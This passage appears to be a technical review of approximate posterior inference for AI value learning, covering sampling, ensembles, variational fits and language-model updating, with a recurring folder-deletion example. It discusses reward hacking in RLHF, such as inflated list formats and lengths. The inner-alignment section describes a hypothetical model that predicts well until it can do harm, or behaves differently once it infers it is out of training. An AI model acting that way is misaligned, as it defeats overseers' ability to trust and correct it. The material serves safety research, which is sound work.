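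These numbers seem to conflict with a well-known result from cognitive science. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) examines how many draws a person should make before a decision if each draw takes time. In its basic model, one of two options is correct. Choosing it earns 1, and choosing the other either earns nothing or loses 1. If the probability that a given option is correct is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a person who makes one draw chooses correctly two thirds of the time, and someone who knows the whole posterior does so three quarters of the time. Vul and colleagues found that when the wrong choice loses 1, one draw per decision is best as long as acting takes less than ten times as long as drawing.

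The two cases differ in their payoffs. If deleting the folder cost only 1 under B, the exact agent's expected payoff would be 0.996, and that of an agent that looked at one draw would be 0.994. Missing the rare hypothesis would hardly matter, because the best action would be the one that is right under the most probable hypothesis, which a single draw usually finds. With a loss of 1000, the best action depends on the hypothesis that a small sample is most likely to miss.

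Vul and colleagues expect people to use more draws when more is at stake. Across 25 earlier experiments, they found a correlation of 0.61 between the stakes and the number of draws people seemed to use, with both on a logarithmic scale. They also cite a statistics textbook by Gelman and colleagues, which advises that 100 draws are often enough but that 2,500 or more may be needed to avoid discounting rare events. In the folder case, the assistant is still wrong one time in eight with 2,500 perfect draws.

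### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Nobody has a perfect sampler for a large set of reward functions. The most common substitute is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which builds a list of samples by moving from one hypothesis to another. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a typical procedure. The chain starts at a random reward function. At each step, it picks a neighbouring reward function, solves the planning problem for it, and computes how probable the person's observed behaviour would be under it. If the neighbour has a higher posterior probability than the current reward function, the chain moves there. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the neighbour's posterior probability divided by the current one's. Whether or not it moves, it then adds its current position to the list. The method needs only ratios of posterior probabilities, so the denominator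 in Bayes' rule cancels.

As the number of steps goes to infinity, the share of time that the chain spends at each hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's posterior probability, provided the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. Suppose a chain starts among hypotheses like A and can reach B only by passing through a hypothesis with a posterior probability of one in a million. In the long run, it spends one step in a million there, so a run of 1,000 steps has only about a 0.1% chance of getting across. Until it crosses, its output looks the same as that of a chain that has settled on the right answer.

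According to *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a chain that proposes large random jumps rejects most of them, while one that proposes small jumps produces very similar draws. A thousand similar draws may carry no more information than a few dozen independent ones. The paper uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the slope of the posterior to propose distant hypotheses that are still fairly probable. This explores one region much more efficiently, but the slope around A gives no information about a separate region around B.

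Ramachandran and Amir introduced Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in 2007 with a Markov chain method called PolicyWalk, which researchers still use on small problems. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this kind of sampling can draw from the true posterior over rewards but scales poorly to higher dimensions. A newer method, ValueWalk, saves time by sampling mainly over the values of actions and then computing the rewards those values imply.

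In practice, researchers use short lists of samples. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discards 100 warm-up steps, collects 200 draws and generally keeps 50 of them, spaced out to reduce their similarity. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) collects 200, 500 and 1,000 draws in its three environments and keeps every second one. Even if the draws were independent, a hypothesis with posterior probability 0.002 would be missing from a list of 50 about 90% of the time, and from a list of 500 about 37% of the time. Both papers use the draws to decide which demonstrations to ask for, which may not depend on rare hypotheses. They also restart the chain whenever new demonstrations arrive, so a hypothesis missed in one run may appear in the next.

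### Sampling in inverse reward design

Inverse reward design adds a second difficulty because its normalizing constant, a sum over every reward function the engineer might have written, changes with the candidate reward and so does not cancel when the chain compares two candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums over a finite sample of reward functions, and they found that adding the candidate itself to the sample helped. The other uses the constant from a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, which sums over paths instead of reward functions. The robot then treats the written reward as if it were a set of demonstrations in the training environment, with more demonstrations for a more skilled engineer.

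Later work used variants of the first method. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) changed how the candidate enters the sum. *Active Inverse Reward Design* stores a sample of paths for each reward function the engineer could have written, then reuses them to score every candidate, so the compute-intensive planning happens only once. It also shortens the sum by having the engineer choose from a small set of reward functions.

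Running the chain longer does not make any of these shortcuts more accurate, because the chain converges on the posterior implied by the approximate constant, which corresponds to a slightly different model of the engineer. *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2023) tested how much this matters with simulated people who demonstrated tasks such as pushing a box and closing a door. A robot that ignored the constant inferred inaccurate rewards. The most accurate method was double Metropolis–Hastings, which runs a second chain inside the first so that the unknown constants cancel.

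Safety also depends on how the robot uses its draws. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the engineer writes a separate reward function for each training environment, a Markov chain samples the combined posterior, and the robot plans with the average of the draws. A rare, disastrous weight can dominate that average, as B does in the folder case, so the decision can reverse if the draws miss it.

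Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two ways of planning for the worst draw. The robot could use the single draw under which its whole path scored worst, or it could pick the worst draw separately at each step. Picking separately was substantially more robust. They suggest that this was a side effect of sampling, because a whole-path minimum needs one draw that gets the worst case right for every type of terrain at once. Suppose the map has three unfamiliar terrains and each draw has an independent one-in-ten chance of treating each terrain as disastrous. For each terrain, a list of 100 draws will almost certainly include one that treats it as disastrous, but there is less than a 10% chance that at least one of them treats all three that way.

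### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws hypotheses from a convenient distribution $g$, called the proposal, and corrects for the difference by giving each draw a weight:

$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i V(\theta_i)}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{p(\theta_i)}{g(\theta_i)}$$

The estimate converges to the exact expected value as the number of draws grows, as long as $g$ gives nonzero probability to every hypothesis that $p$ does. It is unreliable when a few draws have nearly all the weight, because the agent then decides based on those few.

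Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, worked out how many draws are enough. Let $L = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,g)$. If the logarithms of the weights, for hypotheses drawn from $p$, cluster around their average $L$, then about $e^{L}$ draws are both necessary and sufficient. For the version of the estimate that divides by the number of draws instead of the sum of the weights, they show that with $e^{L+t}$ draws

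$$\mathbb{E}\,|\text{error}| \le \|V\| \left(e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{P(\log w > L + t/2)}\right),$$

where $\|V\|$ is the root-mean-square value of the action under $p$ and the probability is also under $p$. The weighted average above has a similar bound. With only $e^{L-t}$ draws, it can fail badly. Consider all the hypotheses whose log-weights are below $L - t/2$. Their true total probability may be close to zero, but the estimate puts it at exactly 1 with probability at least $1 - e^{-t/2}$, since none of the hypotheses that matter have turned up. For $t = 10$, this happens more than 99% of the time.

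Using the prior as the proposal is simple because the importance weights are then the likelihoods, but it becomes infeasible as the agent learns more. In the earlier space of 50 features with ten possible weights each, if the evidence narrows every feature to two equally likely weights, the KL divergence from prior to posterior is $50\log 5$. The method then needs about $5^{50}$ draws, or roughly $10^{35}$.

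A small absolute error is not enough for rare events. B has probability 0.002, so even an estimate of zero is off by only 0.002. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that accuracy relative to the size of the probability requires about $e^{L_B}$ draws, where $L_B$ is the KL divergence between the posterior restricted to the rare event and the proposal. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) sharpens this result with a simple necessary and sufficient condition. The formula gives 1/0.002, or 500, draws if the assistant samples from its exact posterior, and 2 if it uses a proposal that picks A and B equally often. With 100 draws, the assistant wrongly deletes the folder 82% of the time using the exact posterior and about once in 2,300 decisions using that proposal.

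People may use a similar strategy. Extreme events come to mind more easily than ordinary ones, and *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* argues that this bias could be a rational use of limited time and mental resources. For an artificial agent, the designer has to know roughly where the disasters are in order to build the proposal distribution, so importance sampling, though it works well for anticipated dangers, doesn't help with any that nobody has thought of.

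### Particle filters

A particle filter extends importance sampling to evidence that arrives over time. It starts with a set of weighted hypotheses, called particles, and multiplies each particle's weight by the likelihood of each new observation under that hypothesis. Once a few particles have most of the weight, the filter draws a new set from the old one in proportion to the weights, which Chatterjee and Diaconis describe as replicating some particles and killing off others. For a fixed sequence of observations, the filter's approximation approaches the exact posterior as the number of particles grows.

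Resampling only copies particles that are already in the set, so a hypothesis that loses all its particles cannot return. Suppose the assistant starts with 1,000 particles, 10 of which are B. After it sees the owner throw away the first file, resampling leaves two copies of B on average, and none 13% of the time. Suppose two copies survive, and the filter keeps resampling after each new observation even though these observations carry no information about the folder. B's expected share stays at 0.002, but B disappears by chance within five rounds with probability 54% and within ten with probability 71%. If this continued indefinitely, every particle would eventually hold the same hypothesis, which would be B with probability 0.2%.

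If the particle filter loses B, the system will delete the folder every time from then on, whereas missing B in a list drawn fresh for each decision affects only that decision. Engineers can reduce this risk by resampling less often, or by following each round of resampling with a few Markov chain steps that move particles to nearby hypotheses. Those steps can recover B only if the chain can reach it from the remaining particles.

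### Ensembles of trained models

Language models are too large for any of these methods in their standard form, so engineers often train several models and treat them as draws from a posterior. Most of this work concerns reward models, which are trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then adjusts a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If this optimization goes too far, the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates, and true quality falls while the score keeps rising, a problem called overoptimization or reward hacking. If reward models trained with different random seeds overrate different responses, their disagreement can serve as a warning.

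No general theorem guarantees that such an ensemble approaches the posterior. As the ensemble grows, its average approaches the average over all random seeds, so if most seeds lead to the same mistake, a larger ensemble will make it too.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the idea with a 7-billion-parameter reward model that replaced human judges and supplied the true score. They used its preferences to train ensembles of five much smaller reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They combined each ensemble's scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for variance, then picked the best-scoring response from up to 12,500 candidates. All three rules improved the true score compared with a typical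 single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. When they instead trained the language model by reinforcement learning, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only with a small added penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

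All five members of those ensembles started from the same pretrained network. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether that matters. They pretrained five networks at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each network five times, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models from different pretrained networks chose different responses from the same sixteen more than half the time. On a summarization task, summaries chosen by an ensemble of five separately pretrained models beat those of the original language model 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that shared one pretrained network and 85.3% for an average single model.

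Reward hacking still occurred. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers in list format rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length in one task, but in another that rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues found that every member of the ensemble gave these habits high scores, so no way of combining the scores would have revealed the problem. They point to earlier evidence that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data, which is where optimization pushes the language model.

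They used preferences from real people and looked for specific hacks, so their less optimistic results are probably a better guide to practice than those of Coste and colleagues.

Much of the work since then has tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need or make better use of disagreement among their members. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one network with three output layers did about as well as three full reward models. This saves computation, but the output layers share even more of their errors than separate models do. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles with small trainable additions throughout the network resisted reward hacking better than ensembles that varied only the output layer. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) builds uncertainty about the reward into the training of the language model,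 and *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward wherever ensemble members disagree or human ratings vary.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that the usual ways of combining scores all follow from one formula for a cautious reward,

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right].$$

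The formula gives the mean when $\beta$ is very large and the minimum when $\beta$ is close to zero. Keeping the first two terms of its expansion gives the mean minus a variance penalty. In the folder case with $\beta = 1$, the formula gives deletion a value of about −994 under the exact posterior. If no member of the ensemble represents B, the value is +1 for every $\beta$, so choosing a more cautious $\beta$ cannot make up for the missing hypothesis.

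An ensemble cannot detect such a gap from its own scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved this by writing each judge's score as the true quality of the response plus an offset and an error. If one adds some amount to the true quality and subtracts the same amount from every judge's error, all the scores stay the same. The scores therefore fit a world in which the judges are right just as well as one in which they share a mistake. With $J$ equally noisy judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth

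$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. In tests with small models, a panel of four was worth about 1.5. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because Afrin and Shihab measured the errors against another learned judge, and noise in that judge looks exactly like an error that the whole panel shares.

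Ensembles still helped a little on school mathematics problems, where averaging five judges picked correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than relying on one. None of the more elaborate rules clearly beat the plain average. To bound the judges' shared errors, Afrin and Shihab propose comparing the panel with two outside measures of quality whose own errors are unrelated. With 80 pairs of responses, the bound was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a precise one would require about 100,000 pairs.

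## Variational and learned approximations of the posterior

Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member of a family of simpler distributions. The designer chooses the family, often Gaussians (bell curves), and an optimizer adjusts the mean and spread until the fit stops improving. This is usually much faster than running a Markov chain, but if the family is too simple to match the posterior, more optimization will not remove the error.

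### The direction of the divergence

The usual measure of closeness is $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, where $p$ is the posterior and $q$ the approximation. If $Z$ is the denominator in Bayes' rule, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q(\theta) - \log P(\theta)P(h \mid \theta)\big] + \log Z.$$

The agent cannot compute $Z$, but $\log Z$ is the same for every $q$, so the optimizer can ignore it. The remaining terms are averages over $q$, which is easy to sample from. *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues, 2019) says that researchers use $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ largely out of convenience. The opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, needs averages over the posterior, which the agent cannot compute.

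The choice affects which errors the agent makes. Suppose an assistant is unsure whether its user likes having meetings rescheduled. Its posterior over the value of rescheduling has two equal peaks, at +5 and −5, each a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The designer wants to fit a single Gaussian to this posterior.

| Gaussian fit | KL($q$‖$p$) | KL($p$‖$q$) |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the peak at +5 (mean 5, standard deviation 1) | 0.69 | 24.3 |
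| Covers both peaks (mean 0, standard deviation 5.1) | 3.7 | 0.94 |

Minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ selects a fit that covers one peak. Each hypothesis contributes $q\log(q/p)$ to the total, which is zero wherever $q$ is zero, so leaving out a peak adds nothing directly. The only penalty is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, because $q$ is twice as high as $p$ at the peak it covers. The assistant then expects rescheduling to be worth +5, when the posterior average is 0. With a different starting point for the optimizer, it might equally have expected −5.

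Minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ selects the broad fit, because each hypothesis now contributes $p\log(p/q)$, which becomes very large if a hypothesis is likely under $p$ but has almost no probability under $q$. The broad fit has the correct mean and variance, but it puts 30% of its probability between −2 and 2, where the posterior has about 0.1%.

A broad fit can still understate the risk of a large loss. In the folder case, a Gaussian that matches the mean and variance of the value of deleting has mean −1.002 and standard deviation 44.7. It replaces a small chance of disaster with a large chance of moderate losses. An agent that maximizes expected value would still correctly leave the folder alone. But a guardrail that used the Gaussian to compute the probability of losing more than 500 would get about 3 in $10^{29}$ instead of 0.002, because a loss of 500 lies 11 standard deviations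 from the mean.

### How much a factorized Gaussian shrinks the uncertainty

With many reward weights, designers often simplify further by treating the weights as independent, so that $q$ is a product of one-dimensional distributions. This factorized, or mean-field, approximation works badly when the weights are correlated in the posterior, as they will be if the evidence concerns combinations of them. For example, a robot that watches people cross ground where grass and gravel are always mixed may learn the sum of the two weights precisely but little about either one.

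Suppose the posterior over two weights is Gaussian, each weight has variance $\sigma^2$, and their correlation is $r$. Measured from the means, the posterior's log-density is

$$-\frac{\theta_1^2 - 2r\,\theta_1\theta_2 + \theta_2^2}{2\sigma^2(1-r^2)} + \text{constant}.$$

Let $q$ have the correct means and variances $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$. Because $q$ treats the weights as independent, the cross term averages to zero, which leaves

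$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{2\sigma^2(1-r^2)} - \frac{1}{2}\log s_1^2 - \frac{1}{2}\log s_2^2 + \text{constant}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $s_1^2$ to zero gives

$$s_1^2 = (1-r^2)\,\sigma^2,$$

and likewise for $s_2^2$. This is the variance that the first weight would have if the agent already knew the second. With more than two weights, the fit gives each one the variance it would have if the agent knew all the others.

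At a correlation of 0.95, the variance falls to 0.0975 of its true value and the standard deviation to 0.31. A harm that occurs when one weight lies at least two standard deviations below its mean has a true probability of 2.3%. Under the approximation, that threshold is 6.4 standard deviations below the mean, and the probability drops below one in ten billion. If an action is worth +1 normally and −100 when the harm occurs, its true expected value is −1.3, but the agent calculates +1 and takes the action. The narrow fit also leads the agent to underestimate how much it has left to learn, which reduces its incentive to explore.

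The fit can overstate or understate the uncertainty in a combination of weights. In the grass and gravel case, suppose the correlation is −0.95. The sum of the two weights has a standard deviation of $0.32\sigma$, but the fit gives $0.44\sigma$. The difference between them has a standard deviation of $1.97\sigma$, and the fit again gives $0.44\sigma$, less than a quarter of the true value. The robot is slightly too cautious on mixed ground like the ground it learned from, but badly overconfident about a route that replaces gravel with grass, because the value of that change depends on the difference. The fit reduces the probability that the difference lies more than two true standard deviations from the mean on one side from 2.3% to about 2 in $10^{19}$.

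A Gaussian family that includes correlations could match this posterior exactly, but with 1,000 weights, the optimizer would have to fit 500,500 variances and covariances instead of 1,000 variances. Minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ within the factorized family would give each weight its correct variance but would still understate the uncertainty about the difference, at $1.41\sigma$.

### Small divergences with large errors

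The divergence in that example is 1.16, which is not unusually large. Huggins and colleagues note that the divergence between a variational approximation and the posterior can easily range from 1 to nearly 500. They also prove that much smaller values do not guarantee accurate means and variances. In one construction, the approximation is a standard Gaussian and the posterior is a Student t-distribution, which has a similar shape but fatter tails. $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ stays below 0.12, while the true variance can exceed the approximate one by any factor. The missing variance comes from extreme values that the Gaussian almost never produces, so they barely affect the divergence, which is an average over the Gaussian. In another construction, the divergence stays below 0.9, while the approximate mean can be wrong by any number of posterior standard deviations.

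If an action's value has a limited range, Pinsker's inequality bounds the error in its expected value. A divergence of 0.12 keeps the total variation distance below 0.245, so the expected value is wrong by at most 0.245 times the range. In the folder case, this bound allows an error of 245, but an error of just over 1 is enough to reverse the decision.

*Practical bounds on the error of Bayesian posterior approximations* (2018) finds that a small enough divergence can ensure accurate means and quantiles if neither distribution has too large a variance, but that it cannot be relied on for accurate variances. *Convergence of Sparse Variational Inference in Gaussian Processes Regression* (2020) gives a case where it can. Gaussian process regression puts a probability distribution over functions, and both the exact and approximate predictions at any point are Gaussian. A small divergence between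 two Gaussians limits the difference between their means and variances. This result might apply to a reward model built as a Gaussian process, but not to a posterior with a second peak or fat tails.

Huggins and colleagues also measured the effect of correlation in a small regression problem with two coefficients, 25 data points and correlated inputs. The posterior's overall spread was 0.93. A factorized fit that minimized $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ misjudged the standard deviations by 0.73, and using that fit as a proposal for importance sampling reduced the error only to 0.49. Minimizing a divergence that averages over the posterior instead reduced the error to 0.09, though the fit still missed the correlation. Allowing correlations in the approximating family brought the error below 0.01.

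Sometimes rewriting the model is enough to make the approximation accurate. In a standard problem about the effects of a treatment at eight schools, each school's effect depends strongly on how much the effects vary between schools. Huggins and colleagues expressed the effects in units of that variation, which removed most of the dependence and reduced the error in the standard deviations from 1.1 to 0.03. The designer of a value learner could similarly choose reward features that the evidence can separate.

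### Training a network to output the posterior

A Markov chain or a variational fit normally starts again whenever the evidence changes. Amortized inference instead trains a neural network that maps any history to hypotheses or their probabilities. Training takes a lot of computation, but each later answer takes very little.

One way to train such a network is by simulation. The designer draws a hypothesis from the prior, simulates how a person would behave if it were true, and trains the network to give that hypothesis a high probability when it sees that behaviour. The average loss is

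$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta,h}\big[\log q(\theta \mid h)\big] = \mathbb{E}_h\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid h)\big)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

This direction of the divergence penalizes missing hypotheses, and the designer can minimize it without computing any posteriors. But the loss is an average over simulated histories, so it can be small even when the network makes large errors on unusual ones. Suppose the network gives hypothesis B a probability of one in a million when the true posterior probability is 0.002. The divergence for that history is 0.013. If only one simulated history in 10,000 is of this kind, the mistake adds about a millionth to the average loss, too little to notice during training.

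The loss does not constrain the network's output on histories that the simulator never produces. An exact agent has a warning sign in such cases, because every hypothesis gives the history a low likelihood. A network that outputs only probabilities over hypotheses lacks this sign, because those probabilities add up to 1 however low the likelihoods are. If real people behave differently from the simulated ones, the network may be confident only because it was confident about the most similar histories in training.

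Yoshua Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* proposes amortized inference on a much larger scale. The hypotheses would be computer programs that explain the available data, with more prior weight on shorter programs. A network would learn to sample plausible hypotheses, including those that predict harm from a proposed action, and the system would use them to bound the probability of harm. Bengio would use a network mainly because it can generalize across an exponential number of hypotheses. He also expects that a larger network and longer training could make the approximation as accurate as desired, without more data.

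Bengio divides the network's possible errors into three kinds. The network may get the probabilities of the right hypotheses slightly wrong, which designers can measure and allow for. It may include false hypotheses, which mostly makes the system too cautious. Or it may miss plausible hypotheses, which he considers the serious danger because the system could then be confidently wrong about harm. Drawing samples from the network doesn't reveal the missed hypotheses, because one given a probability of one in a million will turn up only about once in a million draws.

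Bengio's main remedy is to train the network on hypotheses from a second, more exploratory source. The network can also keep sampling when a decision is difficult, much as the Go program AlphaGo searches ahead to improve on its first guess. He adds that if the system can translate human theories into the language it uses for hypotheses, designers could check that it has considered everything in the scientific literature, so that it would miss only theories that people have also missed.

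That last safeguard works better for general facts about the world than for an individual's values. No published theory covers the possibility that a particular folder holds the only copy of somebody's records. The exploratory source would have to produce that hypothesis, and whether it does depends on how well the designer anticipated the kinds of things people care about.

### Guarantees for many models and systems with one

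A network trained to sample hypotheses represents more than one of them, but most trained networks do not do so explicitly. Researchers disagree about whether guarantees for Bayesian learners apply to these other networks. Much of the debate took place in the comments on Michael Cohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that a trained model pursues the intended goal. The concern is that training might select a model that has a goal of its own and predicts accurately until it has an opportunity to do harm.

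Cohen's learner imitates a human demonstrator and keeps a weighted set of models of what the demonstrator would do. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator for help with the remaining probability. If one model assigns two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another assigns them 0.6 and 0.4, the learner takes them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3 and asks for help with probability 0.1. As long as the true model remains in the set, the learner is never more likely to take an action than the demonstrator would be. If the true model has a positive prior weight, the theorem limits the probability of any event that would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, and the learner asks for help less and less often.

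A critic objected that a single trained network gives no such protection. Training by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, resembles a search for the most probable hypothesis. If that hypothesis is harmful, the system contains no other models whose predictions could differ from it.

According to Cohen, the error bound for a learner that averages over all its hypotheses grows with the logarithm of $1/w$, where $w$ is the prior weight of the truth, while the bound for a learner that uses only the most probable hypothesis grows with $1/w$. If $w$ is one in a million, the bounds are about 14 and a million, ignoring constant factors. The second learner can make that many errors if each of a million wrong hypotheses makes its one mistake at a different time, so that the learner has to discard them one by one. Cohen considers this unrealistic early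 in learning, because at least half of the wrong hypotheses would probably fail to predict the first paragraph of text.

Keeping many models does not remove the difficulty entirely. Another participant argued that competent harmful models would rarely make mistakes that expose them, so the number of times the learner must ask for help could grow in proportion to the ratio of the harmful models' prior weight to the true model's. If the true model takes 100 more bits to describe than a harmful one, a prior that favours short descriptions makes that ratio about $2^{100}$, or $10^{30}$. Cohen expected the true model to be simpler, since a harmful model has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it. The participant replied that a program can be shorter than the calculations it runs.

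A defender of the Bayesian approach answered the objection about single networks by denying a sharp line between gradient descent and Bayesian inference. The defender argued that any effective learning algorithm must come close to Bayesian performance under some rich prior, and that training from several random starting points might produce something like the set of most probable models. The critic expected these models to be too similar to each other. Later ensemble experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues partly support both views, since separately pretrained reward models often disagreed but still made some of the same errors.

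The defender also proposed training a network to recognize when it should ask. It would make predictions in a large number of synthetic worlds, where mistakes do no harm. If it gave outcome $i$ a probability $p_i$ when the true probability was $q_i$, it would score

$$1 - (1-\delta)\max_i \frac{p_i + \epsilon}{q_i + \epsilon}$$

for small positive $\delta$ and $\epsilon$, and it would score 0 for asking. With $\delta = 0.1$, an accurate prediction earns 0.1, and predicting is worse than asking whenever the network overstates some outcome by more than about 11%. Designers could then measure how often it fails. If it runs without failure in $n$ synthetic worlds, each for as long as its planned deployment, its probability of failure in another such world is on the order of $1/n$. The defender acknowledged that this would require a prohibitive amount of computation, though not an exponential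 amount.

The critic replied that training a network on a score doesn't guarantee that it will aim for that score. A network with access to text from the internet could work out that it was no longer in training, for instance from the date, and behave differently. The defender answered that this cannot happen if the real world is effectively another draw from the distribution that generated the synthetic worlds. They largely agreed that the argument depends on this assumption, but the critic doubted that it would hold for any system capable enough to be competitive.

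Cohen's proof relies on a set of models that can disagree, so it does not apply to a network used alone. The defender's proposal would replace the proof with statistical evidence from tests, a different kind of assurance that covers only conditions similar to those tested. The same applies to Bengio's network. Although it can represent many hypotheses, a theorem about the posterior applies to it only to the extent that its outputs match the posterior.

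### Bayesian updating in language models

Designers can describe a person's choices to a language model and ask what the person probably wants, instead of building an explicit posterior. Several researchers have suggested that language models approximate Bayesian inference when they learn from examples in a prompt (in-context learning).

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this using the martingale property, which requires that a current belief equal the average of possible future beliefs. They gave each model a series of observations, let it generate more, and fed those back to it. Since the generated data contain no new information, a Bayesian model's predictions should not drift on average. The models included Llama 2 and Mistral, with 7 billion parameters each, and GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

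The simplest test used 50 flips of a biased or fair coin. When the models generated another 25 flips, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, though GPT-4 did not for two of the three coins. Failures were more common when the models generated 100 flips. In a test with 100 draws from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 deviated under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test in plain language, in which they read whether each of 80 patients had a symptom and a disease. Falck and colleagues also checked whether uncertainty shrank at the correct rate as data accumulated. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few observations.

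Some of these failures may come from occasional departures from Bayesian behaviour. Falck and colleagues point out that even a small chance of departing at each step adds up over a long sequence. With a 1% chance per step, a model would depart at least once in 22% of sequences of 25 steps and 63% of sequences of 100. An agent that plans by imagining long sequences of future observations would have the same problem. However, the data were deliberately artificial, and the models are several generations old.

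*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) introduced a Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, which measures how closely a model's changes in belief match those that Bayes' rule requires. Among the pretrained models tested, larger and more capable ones were more consistent. This trend does not establish that any of them is accurate enough for a particular guarantee.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) argues that a single accuracy score is not enough, because models can fail in several ways. It first tests whether a model's probabilities for future political, economic and technological events are consistent with each other. Inconsistent probabilities allow a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. For example, a model that gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its opposite 0.5 would pay 1.10 for two bets that together return 1. The paper measures the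 probabilities in separate conversations and then within a single conversation, where the test is easier to pass. A model that fails this test has no well-defined posterior to compare with the exact one.

The closest tests to value learning involve booking flights. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), an agent keeps a posterior over how much a user cares about features such as price and carrier. It updates on each of the user's requests, then must choose well from new sets of flights without further instructions. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) uses a related task from Qiu and colleagues, in which an assistant recommends one of three flights in each round and learns about the user as it goes. The paper compares models against an exact Bayesian assistant, including one language model fine-tuned to imitate that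 assistant and another fine-tuned on an oracle's recommendations. It concludes that Bayesian fine-tuning makes a model as Bayesian as its beliefs allow, which would mean that the model makes good use of its beliefs about the user and that its remaining errors come from the beliefs themselves.

A good score on such a task is weak evidence that a model handles rare hypotheses well. If two of 1,000 simulated users have an unusual and important preference, a model that fails both loses only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. Tests of predictions have the same weakness. In the folder case, it would take about 170,000 independent observations to measure the chance of a second discarded file precisely enough to distinguish the exact assistant's prediction from that of an assistant that has dropped B.

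## Planning with a short horizon or a limited search

An agent with a perfect posterior can still act unsafely if its planner looks only a few steps ahead, simplifies the future or samples only a small part of it. With any of these shortcuts, the planner can miss the plan that a guarantee depends on, such as gathering evidence before acting.

### A question that costs 0.1

Suppose the assistant with the folder of old files has an exact posterior that gives hypothesis B a probability of 0.002. It can ask the owner about the folder instead of watching for another day. Asking reduces the reward by 0.1 and reveals which hypothesis is true, and later rewards count as much as immediate ones. The expected reward is $-0.1 + 0.998 = 0.898$ for asking and then deleting the folder only if A is true, −1.002 for deleting at once, and 0 for doing nothing, so an optimal planner asks.

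A one-step planner compares only immediate rewards. It values asking at −0.1, because the benefit arrives a step later, so it does nothing.

The QMDP rule, which Littman and colleagues introduced in 1995, looks further ahead but misjudges what the agent will know. It works out how good each action would be if the agent were certain of a hypothesis from then on, and averages the results:

$$Q(a) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid h)\, Q_\theta(a)$$

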